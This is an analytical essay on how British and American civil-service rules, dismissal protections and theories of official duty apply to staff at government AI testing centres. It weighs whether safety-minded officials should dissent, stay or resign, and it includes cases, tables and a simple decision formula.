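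A sensible law would therefore guarantee that the centre publishes regularly, has a seat in White House discussions and has enough money for several years. It would leave thresholds and test methods to rules that the centre could tighten as well as loosen. The AI Security and Innovation Act already leaves the technical definitions to officials, so its main faults are in its provisions on the centre itself. Congress could fix these fairly easily by changing "may" to "shall" in the clause on publication and removing the limit of 15 experts.

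The sponsors will probably get the chance, because any bill that isn't law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and they will have to introduce it again.

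## What may an impartial official with strong views on AI risk do?

Some staff at a government AI testing centre will think AI could kill everyone. Britain and the United States both let career officials hold such views, but the two countries place different limits on how officials act on them.

### The British rules

The Civil Service Code has four values. Integrity means putting public service above one's own interests, and honesty means being truthful and open. Objectivity means basing advice and decisions on rigorous analysis of the evidence. Impartiality means judging each case on its merits and serving governments of different parties equally well.

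The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires the government to publish a code containing these values, and the code forms part of civil servants' terms of employment. An official who breaks it can lose their job, but breaking it is not in itself a crime. The code applies to researchers at the AI Security Institute as it does to other civil servants.

The Code also specifically bars officials from ignoring inconvenient facts, letting their personal political views determine their advice, or disclosing official information without authority. Once ministers have made a decision, officials may not frustrate it by failing to act.

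The 2010 Act exempts special advisers from the requirements of objectivity and impartiality, because ministers hire them partly for political advice. They must still act with honesty and integrity. A minister who wants someone in the department to campaign openly for tougher AI rules can therefore appoint a special adviser.

### The American rules

The United States has no single equivalent. The best-known restriction, the Hatch Act of 1939, concerns party politics. Federal employees may not campaign while on duty, ask for political donations, or use their position to influence an election. An official can tell colleagues that AI companies should slow down, but can't urge them at work to vote for a candidate who agrees. National Security Agency staff may not take an active part in party campaigns even off duty. This restriction matters more now that the agency decides which AI models the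 government reviews.

The Constitution gives officials' speech only limited protection. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo saying that a sworn statement used to get a search warrant contained serious errors, and alleged that his superiors punished him for the memo. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment does not protect statements that public employees make as part of their jobs. If an official speaks as a private citizen about a public issue, courts weigh the official's interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running the office.

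Seven former staff of the Environmental Protection Agency are now testing that protection in court (Wagner, 2026, *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations*). They signed an open "declaration of dissent" in a personal capacity, and they say the agency chose to fire them because they had fewer job protections than other signatories.

Neither American nor British conflict-of-interest rules treat a belief about AI as a financial interest. The American rules are stricter. Federal officials commit a crime if they work on a particular matter that would directly affect their own finances, those of a spouse or minor child, or those of a company with which they are negotiating for a job, unless they have an exemption or a waiver. Ethics rules also generally keep new officials out of matters involving a recent employer for a year, though an ethics officer can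 make an exception. British officials must declare shareholdings and other business interests that their position would let them advance, then follow their department's instructions.

### Posts that became easier to dismiss from

American agencies normally have to give career officials notice and reasons before firing them. The officials can then appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent tribunal. In 2026 the Trump administration removed these rights from some senior staff by moving their jobs into a category called Schedule Policy/Career.

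Trump created the category, as Schedule F, in October 2020. Biden abolished it in 2021, and Trump revived it on his first day back in office. OPM, the government's personnel agency, issued the detailed rule in February 2026, and on 3 June Trump signed an order moving people into the category. According to FedManager's *Schedule Policy/Career Takes Effect as Agencies Begin 8,000 Employee Conversions*, the order covered 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, about 97 per cent of them at or above the top grade of the main pay scale.

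The appendix to the order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (Federal Register, 2026), lists the jobs by title. At NIST, the testing centre's parent agency, it covers senior and supervisory policy advisers but no research scientists. It also covers many analysts and advisers at the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, which Commerce used against Anthropic's models that June. Lawfare warns that some people with listed titles may not have been moved to Schedule Policy/Career, but expects the administration to add more positions later.

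The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that the administration counts viewing or circulating unpublished policy proposals as "policy-influencing" work. That could cover almost anyone who comments on a draft AI order.

Under the order, agencies will fill these posts on merit, not political affiliation. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said officials risk removal if their personal views get in the way of carrying out lawful orders (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*). OPM (2026) says the rule preserves protections against political discrimination and retaliation for whistleblowing, but the employing agency now enforces them instead of the separate Office of Special Counsel. Whistleblower complaints go to the agency's own general counsel (Defense One, 2026), so an official who accuses the agency's leaders of retaliation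 must rely on those leaders' lawyer.

Unions and non-profits are challenging the new category in at least three lawsuits. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress meant the exception for policy-making jobs to cover political appointees, not career staff. The administration replies that Congress let the president make "necessary" exceptions to the civil service rules, and that officials with real policy-making power must answer to him.

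No court had blocked the category by mid-November. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, both sides in *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* had finished their written arguments over whether to dismiss the case, but the judge had not ruled. In a second case, *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump*, the government asked the judge in October to dismiss the suit, according to the docket in Karira, Price and Martire (2025).

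The administration lost a related case in October, when Judge Jesse Furman ruled that it could not fire career staff on the basis of the president's constitutional power alone (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). The ruling doesn't settle the dispute over Schedule Policy/Career, because the administration also claims authority for that under the civil service statutes.

### Drafting a paper for lighter rules

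Suppose a career official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe and has been planning compulsory tests for frontier models. A new minister prefers voluntary tests and asks the official for a paper supporting them.

Until the minister decides, a British official may argue against the change, and should if the evidence is against it. The official must also explain what lighter rules could achieve, such as lower costs for start-ups and fewer tests of doubtful value. The official can include the 10 per cent estimate in the advice if they give the reasons for it and say that other experts put the risk much lower. Presenting it as an established finding would mislead the minister.

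Once the minister has chosen voluntary tests, the official has to write the strongest honest paper in support of them. Civil servants regularly explain policies they would not have chosen, so this is less of a betrayal than it may feel. An official who finds the task unbearable can ask for different work, and many managers would prefer that to a reluctant draft.

The minister can't, however, require the official to write something false. If the minister wants the paper to claim, falsely, that experts agree the danger is negligible, the official should refuse to write this, because the Code forbids officials to knowingly mislead Parliament or the public. The official can complain to a manager or to one of the department's nominated officers, and then to the Civil Service Commission.

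An American official in the same position has fewer written duties about the content of advice. They generally have to carry out a lawful instruction to argue for lighter rules, but a 2017 act protects employees who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. Under *Garcetti*, the First Amendment doesn't protect a memo opposing the policy. An official in a Schedule Policy/Career post who is fired over the memo also can't appeal to the independent board.

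The American official is freer than the British one to talk to legislators. Under a 1912 act, federal employees have the right to petition Congress and give it information, though they must send classified material through authorised channels. British civil servants who appear before parliamentary committees speak on behalf of their ministers. A British official who privately briefed a sympathetic MP about the draft would break the Code.

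| What the official does | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Advises against lighter rules before the decision | Allowed | Allowed, but the First Amendment does not protect the memo |
| Leaves out good evidence for lighter rules | Breaches objectivity | No general rule like Britain's, but a manager could treat it as misconduct |
| Deliberately delays the paper after the decision | Breaches the Code | Grounds for dismissal |
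| Gives the unpublished draft to a campaign group | Breaches the Code; may be a crime if the contents are sensitive | Generally breaks ethics rules; a crime if the draft is classified |
| Publishes a personal article against the policy | Needs permission, which a senior official is unlikely to get | Sometimes protected, depending on the job and the disruption |
| Works on the paper while owning shares in an AI developer | Must declare the shares and follow instructions | May be a crime without an exemption or waiver |

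Whistleblowing law is unlikely to protect an official who simply thinks a policy is dangerous. The main American act covers disclosures of illegality and of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. Courts consider how likely the harm is and how soon it might happen, so a 10 per cent chance of disaster at an unknown date would make a weak case. British law covers dangers to health or safety that a worker reasonably believes are "likely", which an appeal tribunal in 2004 took to mean more probable than not. An official would have a much stronger case in either country if they found that a department had hidden a test showing that a model could help make a biological weapon.

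The official should disclose shares, a partner's job at an AI company, any talks about future employment and any active role in a campaign group. Neither country has a form for declaring how likely an official thinks a catastrophe is. Even so, an official who has signed a public statement about human extinction would be sensible to tell their manager, who might otherwise learn of it from a journalist.

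### Paul Christiano and Collin Burns

In March 2024 the technology news site VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the US AI Safety Institute. Its anonymous sources said these employees feared that his links to effective altruism and to the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority would compromise NIST's objectivity. The sources also alleged that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had pushed the appointment through without the usual process. Raimondo named Christiano head of AI safety in April, and no wave of resignations became public.

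In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano publicly estimated a 22 per cent chance of AI taking over and a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, though he warned that his numbers changed from day to day. But few people were better qualified, since he had worked on training language models and had founded a research group that tested them for dangerous abilities.

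Christiano had also been a trustee of a body with the power to choose some of Anthropic's directors, a role he gave up when he took the government job. Ethics rules can deal with a trusteeship this way, but not with an official's opinions. NIST staff could reasonably ask whether he would report a test that found no danger as readily as one that found some. The fair way to answer would have been to look at his published tests, which other researchers could criticise, rather than at his associations.

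Collin Burns had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before the Commerce Department chose him to run CAISI, as the institute was called by April 2026. According to the Washington Post, as relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days on the Job* (2026), he started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Anonymous sources told the Post that officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk.

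Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall for the job while Burns was still going through onboarding. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership.

These accounts differ on who made the decision and why, but their timelines are compatible, since a new director can spend the first four days on paperwork. Commerce gave no reason for changing direction within a week, which makes the Post's explanation more plausible. In August, Representative Ro Khanna asked Commerce about reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, but Khanna (2026) cites the press and so adds no independent evidence.

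There was a legitimate worry about Burns, who had just left Anthropic. The company made some of the most important models CAISI had to test, and the one-year rule would normally have kept Burns, as director, out of decisions about them. Commerce could have given those decisions to a deputy or sought an exception. Britain accepted a similar risk when it hired from the companies whose models it tests. But if the Post is right, the White House objected more because of its quarrel with Anthropic than because of the risk of favouritism, and no ethics rule could have resolved that quarrel.

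### Three views of an official's duty

Political theorists disagree about how far an official's own judgement should count. One position is neutral competence, which Herbert Kaufman described in 1956 as doing the government's work expertly and by objective standards, not out of personal or party loyalty. On this view, an official who prefers compulsory AI tests tells ministers so frankly, then writes a good paper for voluntary tests if ministers choose them. Officials stay out of politics in return for protection from dismissal, so their expertise remains available to ministers after an election.

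Democracy Forward (2026) makes a practical version of this argument in its lawsuit for federal employees' groups, saying that presidents could not carry out their agendas without career expertise. But expertise and values are hard to separate. An official who chooses which AI risks to test for is already deciding what matters, even if they try to act as the "honest broker" that Roger Pielke recommends.

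Those who think officials should be responsive to elected leaders point out that nobody voted for the official. In their view, if voters choose a president who wants fewer AI rules, they should get them, and career staff who obstruct this are taking power that isn't theirs. Trump makes this argument in its strongest form. He says job protections let a "deep state" resist his agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*. A milder form has a long history in Britain, where Robert Armstrong, then head of the civil service, wrote in 1985 that the service had no constitutional role separate from that of the elected government.

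The argument is convincing about decisions but much less so about advice. A president can't respond well to a danger that officials were too afraid to put in a memo. During Covid, British modellers, whose jobs nobody had threatened, were slow to study lockdowns partly because they guessed that politicians would not accept them.

Responsiveness can also become a test of personal loyalty. In 2025 OPM began asking job applicants how they would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*. AFGE (2026), one of the unions that sued, reports that a judge blocked the question for most federal jobs in September 2026, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment, and that OPM replaced it. An applicant who thought Trump's AI policy was reckless but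 would have carried it out faithfully had no good way to answer.

The third position is that officials remain morally responsible for what they help to do. In *The Possibility of Administrative Ethics* (1985), the political theorist Dennis Thompson objected that neutrality seems to let officials only obey or resign. He pointed to other options, such as protesting inside the office, openly refusing a task, or leaking in extreme cases. He thought the more disruptive options needed a stronger justification.

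This fits how most people think about extreme cases, where an official should not help hide a lethal danger just because a minister asked. It is much harder to apply to a disputed forecast. If a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe justifies secretly sabotaging a paper, it would seem to justify almost anything. A colleague who thinks that strict AI rules will delay cures and cost millions of lives could sabotage the next paper on the same grounds. Elected government would not work for long if both did this.

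Neutral competence gives the best answer for the paper on lighter rules, and Thompson's argument adds a reason to refuse outright deception. Neutral competence also depends on the minister wanting honest advice. Officials who can lose their jobs for giving it have more reason to keep quiet instead of advising neutrally.

### Do officials work worse for a president they oppose?

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu, 2023) matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees changed with the president's party, but career staff did not, so at any given time many of them were working for a president from the other party.

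The researchers then looked at procurement officers, who manage government contracts, because cost overruns are a measure of their performance. They compared the same officers before and after the presidency changed hands. Overruns were about 8 per cent larger than average when the officer and the president were from different parties. If a typical contract ran $1 million over budget, a mismatch would add about $80,000. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu think the most likely reason is lower morale.

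An 8 per cent increase is worth worrying about across the whole government, but it is hardly evidence of a deep state. It is unclear how far the finding applies to AI, because party registration is a poor guide to what someone thinks about AI risk, and a policy paper has no budget from which to judge its author's effort. The study gives some support to presidents who want officials to share their aims, but making officials easier to fire won't necessarily raise their morale.

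### Bias or expertise?

Many people who spend years studying advanced AI conclude that it is dangerous. Sceptics could say this may be because the researchers know something that others don't, or because people who were already worried chose to study it.

In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues found that the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. So concern about AI risk is not confined to one movement or to the fellows its donors fund. But in a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, specialists gave a median 3 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The superforecasters may have known too little about AI,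 or the specialists may have been too attached to their subject.

Who chooses to join an office can skew its advice even if everyone in it reasons well. If researchers' estimates of the risk from AI range from 0.1 to 50 per cent and the most worried are the keenest to join a testing institute, its staff will be more worried than the field. The minister may then hear the same opinion from ten people and mistake it for ten independent judgements. An office full of former company executives would have the opposite bias, and their shares would also give them a financial motive to play down the risk.

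Officials who believe AI is risky therefore often have both relevant expertise and a bias, so there is good reason to hire them for their knowledge and to have someone else check their work. They can write down before a test which results would make them less worried, and ask a sceptical colleague to read their draft. Managers can put people who disagree about the risk on the same team. If NIST's leaders were concerned about Christiano's objectivity, giving a respected sceptic access to the same test results would have been more useful than appointing a less qualified head of AI safety.

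## Should safety-minded officials stay or resign when their government opposes their aims?

An official who wants strict AI rules can make the case for lighter rules in one honest paper, then continue with other work. Staying is harder if the government cancels the testing programme the official came to build, or stops publishing its results.

The usual terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or try to improve it by complaining (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work. Managers also listen more carefully to someone who might leave.

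Hirschman noticed that an official who resigns still has to live with the government's policy, whereas a customer who leaves a bad shop no longer has to put up with it. As the policy gets worse, there is more harm to prevent, so the reasons for staying seem to grow stronger just when resigning might do the most good. An official who thinks AI could kill everyone will feel strong pressure to stay, because even a tiny chance of helping can seem to justify keeping almost any post.

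### Dissenters who feel at home

Hirschman drew on *How Could Vietnam Happen?* by James Thomson (1968), who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. Thomson described how the government "domesticated" officials who doubted the war. Colleagues encouraged George Ball, a senior State Department official, to act as the in-house devil's advocate. As the war kept growing, Ball could feel he had fought for what was right and the others could feel they had heard both sides.

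Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials repeatedly gave way on one issue to save their influence for the next. An AI adviser could fall into it by accepting a weak testing rule this year to be included in next year's discussions.

Thomson himself raised the best objection, that the war might have grown faster if Ball had kept quiet or left sooner. Nobody can observe what a dissenter prevented, so the day-to-day work of an official who is achieving nothing may look much like that of one who is preventing a disaster.

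Thomson's account also weakens the case for waiting in a junior post until a policy window opens. He saw specialists lose access as Vietnam became a more sensitive issue, because senior generalists took over. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models sidelined the government's own testers in much the same way.

### Resigning in protest

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck argued that more American officials should resign publicly and explain why. They thought this would inform voters and restrain presidents, even if the official turned out to be wrong. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official criticised the government clearly and by name between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, reports their figures for the twentieth century to that point.

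| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resignations that were protests | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later held an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet leavers who later held an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

Weisband and Franck attributed the difference mainly to Parliament. British ministers who resign keep their seats, which gives them a platform and a route back to office. Weisband and Franck proposed a constitutional amendment to fill the American cabinet with sitting members of Congress. A researcher who resigns from Britain's AI Security Institute has no seat in Parliament, and so can take little reassurance from the British figures.

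Shapiro objected that the figures can't show why protesters didn't return to government. Some may have lost interest, or their party may have lost power. He also doubted that protesters are more principled than people who leave quietly, since some protesters want attention or higher office.

His best example is Robert Bork. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered the Justice Department to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy left rather than do it. Bork, who was next in line, also opposed the firing but carried it out. He later told Congress that another resignation would have crippled the department. After the firing, he kept the prosecution team going and appointed a new special prosecutor. The two departures helped create the pressure that made Nixon hand over his tapes, but someone also had to stay and run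 the investigation.

Lone protesters seldom change a policy. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Hall Hall, 2021) quotes Eric Rubin, a former US ambassador, as saying that someone who resigns may be a "One Day Wonder" in the news and that those who left over the Iraq war did nothing to slow it. According to The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017), Anthony Lake and three other aides left Henry Kissinger's staff without publicising their reasons. Lake later returned to government as President Clinton's national security adviser and held that post in 1993, when several State Department officials resigned publicly over Bosnia.

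Protest resignations remain very rare in some parts of government but have become more common in others. *Exit as Voice* (The Strategy Bridge, 2020) reported that no serving American general or admiral had resigned on principle in the previous 20 years. Clark (2021), in *Should We Stay or Should We Go*, counted more than 100 principled resignations during Trump's first term. In February 2025, the acting US attorney in Manhattan and several other prosecutors resigned rather than drop corruption charges against New York's mayor, as Above the Law recounts. A judge still dismissed the case that April, but barred the government from reviving the charges.

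Clark argues that resignation is most powerful when several senior people threaten it together. In January 2021, Justice Department leaders told Trump that they would resign together if he installed an acting attorney general willing to support his claims of election fraud, and he backed down. A group of AI testers might have some of this leverage if the government needed their judgement on a dangerous model within days. But they would have to be hard to replace, and a White House that already suspected them of disloyalty might be glad to see them go.

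### Quiet resistance and the lesser evil

Some officials stay and work against the policy. In *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006), public administration scholar Rosemary O'Leary called this "guerrilla government", in which career officials act against their superiors' stated or implied wishes. In one of her cases, wildlife officials worked behind the scenes with environmental groups and legislators to get water for Nevada's drying wetlands. In 1990, Congress passed a law that let the government buy water for them.

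O'Leary's cases show that quiet resistance can work, and that some officials who try it know more than their superiors. The main objection is that a mistaken official can use the same methods, and secrecy prevents anyone from correcting the mistake. Quiet resistance could also do particular damage in AI, because companies give government testers unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if a tester secretly passed results to campaigners.

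The philosopher Hannah Arendt was much more suspicious of staying. In her essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, she argued that people who choose the lesser evil soon forget that they have chosen an evil. She also thought that obeying a government amounts to supporting it, because leaders can do very little if enough people refuse to help.

The legal philosopher David Luban examined this argument through two lawyers who stayed in their posts in Nazi Germany. Helmuth James von Moltke opposed the regime and died for his part in the resistance. Bernhard Lösener, a Nazi by conviction, was a legal adviser on Jewish matters and later claimed to have secretly fought the persecution. Both could claim to have lessened some evils. If either claim is true, staying isn't always self-deception, but a guilty official would have had reason to make the same claim as Lösener after the war.

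Luban argues that officials can soften a policy only if their workplace leaves them room to object. This is the best answer to Arendt because officials can check whether they have that room. An official who has changed several drafts in the past year does, while one who has only attended meetings probably doesn't.

Arendt's warning about self-deception and her point that staying helps the government still apply to officials serving an elected government that prefers voluntary AI tests, even though such a government is nothing like the regimes she had in mind. For example, a respected safety researcher who runs a testing centre makes its approvals more believable, even if the tests are too short to find much.

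### Who leaves after an election

Officials who leave take skills with them, and studies disagree about how much elections affect turnover. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* that most of the career civil service is stable. But political factors raised turnover among senior career staff by an estimated 30.9 per cent in some agencies during a president's first three years. If 10 per cent of an agency's senior career staff would normally leave, an increase of that size would raise the figure to about 13 per cent.

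The effect was strongest in agencies whose views differed from the president's. NBER's *Bureaucratic 'Churn' after Presidential Elections* used data on 3.5 million employees and four changes of president between 1988 and 2011. Bolton and colleagues also found some signs that vacancies at the top encourage the next layer of managers to stay in the hope of promotion. The agency may then fill the posts but still lose the experience of those who left.

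Spenkuch and colleagues, whose work on contract officers measured the cost of political mismatch, found no political cycle in departures of career staff between 1997 and 2019. Both findings could be right, since a rise in departures among senior staff in a few agencies would barely affect the average across the whole civil service. The first study is probably the better guide for an AI office that a new president dislikes.

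Neither study covers a period like 2025. That November, Scott Kupor of OPM put the year's departures at about 317,000 and new hires at about 68,000, a net loss of about 249,000 people, or roughly a tenth of the federal civilian workforce. The departures include dismissals, retirements and people who accepted paid leave in return for resigning, so the total is weak evidence of how many people left in protest.

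### Ball, Lind and the people who stayed

Individual departures are easy to misread too. Dean Ball joined the White House science office in mid-April 2025 and announced on 11 August that he had left, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. He was the main staff author of Trump's AI Action Plan, which had come out on 23 July.

Ball wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that most White House offices have little formal power beyond giving advice and depend on the president's backing and on being useful to others. He wrote a first draft of the plan in about two weeks, and the final version was not very different. Getting the agencies to agree to it was much harder. On his first day he had perhaps 20 or 30 minutes to consider each new request, and by the end of the first month he had five at most.

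Ball said he left because the plan was finished and it was time for the next thing. He also said he believed his skills were better suited to other work (quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Dean Ball Appointed Senior Fellow at Foundation for American Innovation*). He did not cite a policy disagreement, so this was not a protest resignation. He has since joined OpenAI to build a team working on frontier AI policy (The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), but that doesn't show why he left government in 2025.

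Ball's four months in government show how much an official can achieve in a short stay with clear ideas and a mandate from the president. A safety-minded official in a hostile government has no such mandate. Ball also left before agencies had carried out most of the plan, and an official who wants to protect a testing programme may need to stay for that stage.

Even less is known about why Thomas Lind, head of policy at the Office of the National Cyber Director, planned to leave. He had previously held leadership posts at the National Security Agency and specialised in Chinese cyber operations (INSA's *Thomas Lind*). Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported his plan in June 2026 but gave no reason for it, and the office did not respond to Axios' request for comment. The article also described a dispute over AI between Lind's boss and the Treasury secretary, but nobody has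 publicly linked it to his decision.

The loss of expertise is clearer than the motive for leaving. A few weeks earlier, Nextgov's *Top White House cyber policy official to soon depart* (2026) had reported that Alexandra Seymour, who had advised a Senate committee on AI, would also leave the cyber office. The office was trying to take a leading role on AI just as officials and companies were questioning whether it could respond to models that were good at hacking.

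The staff who stayed at CAISI have not publicly explained their choice either. Because they stayed, the government had people who could examine Anthropic's safeguards in June 2026, a month before their director resigned. But the centre has not published its results since that month, so the staff may have done more good than outsiders can tell, or made a weak system look stronger than it was.

### Between silence and leaving

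An official who disagrees with a policy can put the objection in writing. The State Department has had a Dissent Channel since the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send a memo to senior leaders, who must reply and may not retaliate. A former official cited by Hall Hall says that diplomats have sent about ten messages a year on average and that only a handful have affected policy. Rubin and 12 colleagues used the channel over Bosnia in 1993 and got a meeting with the secretary of state. Rubin was satisfied with the hearing but warned that a reputation for dissent can still keep someone from getting their next job.

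In Britain, the top official in a department can ask the minister for a written direction before spending money in a way the official considers improper or poor value. The department normally publishes the direction. An AI researcher can't ask for one, but can give the top official evidence for requesting it. Even an ordinary dated memo may be useful later, when a new minister or an inquiry wants to know what the department was told.

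Inspectors general can investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside American agencies. They would be a natural place to report a falsified test result, but not a policy the official simply dislikes. Whistleblowing laws are also unlikely to help someone whose complaint rests on a disputed forecast about AI. Inspectors general are less secure than they used to be. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

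Open letters offer much less protection. The seven fired Environmental Protection Agency staff had signed a "declaration of dissent", released in the summer of 2025, that accused the agency's leaders of ignoring science. Within days the agency put about 140 signatories on leave. It later fired some and suspended others without pay. In September 2026 the agency's largest union accused the agency's head of ending the union's labour contract partly to make it easier to discipline signatories, Government Executive reported.

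Having more signatories also doesn't guarantee that leaders will take a dissent more seriously. Nearly 1,000 State Department employees signed a dissent memo against Trump's 2017 travel ban, and it leaked. Rubin thought the memo damaged trust by confirming the new administration's suspicion of a "deep state". AI officials who want a minister to read their argument will therefore usually do better with a short confidential memo from the few people who know the subject best. A public letter makes more sense when they have given up on persuading the minister, want to reach voters or legislators, and can afford to lose their jobs.

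Officials can also leave a post without breaking with government. Jill Rutter, who resigned as a British Treasury press secretary in 1997, points out that they can ask for another post or retire early. An AI specialist who knows what a testing centre does could work for a congressional committee and tell legislators which documents to request. California needs people who understand the incident reports that SB 53 requires, and Britain's institute hires technical staff of almost any nationality. British officials remain subject to the Official Secrets Act after they leave, and Americans may not reveal classified test results to a new employer.

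### A rule for deciding

An official can compare the good they would do by staying with what would happen if they left. Suppose p is the chance of taking part in a key decision, d is the difference they could make to it, and c is the harm they do by lending the government credibility. R is the net good their likely replacement would do, and W is the good they could do outside. They should stay if:

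p × d − c > R + W

This example uses made-up numbers, on a scale where saving a whole testing programme is worth 100 points. An official who stays has a 30 per cent chance of being present for a decision where they could make a difference worth 20 points, but staying also lends the government credibility, which does 1 point of harm. If the official leaves, their replacement's work and their own work outside government are worth 2 points each. Staying is therefore worth 0.3 × 20 − 1 = 5 points and leaving is worth 2 + 2 = 4, so in this example the official should stay.

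| Input | Starting value | When leaving becomes better, if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being in the room (p) | 30% | Below 25% |
| Difference the official could make (d) | 20 points | Below about 16.7 points |
| Harm from lending credibility (c) | 1 point | Above 2 points |
| Value of the replacement (R) | 2 points | Above 3 points |
| Value of outside work (W) | 2 points | Above 3 points |

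A small fall in an official's chance of taking part in relevant decisions is enough to make resigning the better choice. This chance is also the number officials are most likely to overestimate, because it is flattering to feel needed. Their past record is a better guide than their hopes. Someone who took part in one of the last ten relevant decisions should start from an estimate of about 10 per cent, which makes staying worth only 1 point.

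The replacement can matter as much. If the post would stay empty, R is zero and staying scores 3 points higher than leaving. If an equally good colleague would take the job, R is 5 and leaving scores 2 points higher. In 2025 the federal government hired about one person for every five who left, which strengthened the case for staying in many technical posts. A minister who opposes AI testing might also choose a replacement who would dismantle the programme, in which case R would be negative.

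The harm from lending a government credibility depends heavily on the post. Clark cites the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes, who argued in 2016 that accepting a political appointment affiliates someone with a president in a way that a career job does not. A famous researcher who appears beside the minister at a press conference may lend the government a great deal of credibility, while a junior tester unknown outside the office lends it very little.

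The rule doesn't account for the fact that an official who resigns may never get back in, while one who stays can still leave later. This favours staying when the totals are close. But the same reasoning drives the effectiveness trap, because there is always another decision to stay for. Officials can guard against this by writing down, while they are still calm, what would make them leave, and asking a friend outside government to hold them to it. For example, they might decide to leave if they haven't changed a single draft after a year.

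Some requests should lead an official to resign, however much good they could do by staying. Alexandra Hall Hall, a British diplomat who had been explaining Brexit to American audiences, resigned in December 2019 after 33 years. She believed the government was asking her to tell "half-truths", which she thought violated her duty of integrity. Similarly, an AI official should resign if their minister insists that they describe a failed safety test as a pass and nobody else in government will intervene.

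Waiting for such a request can also make a resignation more effective. Wittes argued that resigning over a specific abuse does more to turn the public against it than resigning in anticipation of abuses. An official who resigns because a minister hid a test result can cite that result, as far as secrecy law allows, instead of relying only on a prediction, as they would have to if they left the day after an election.
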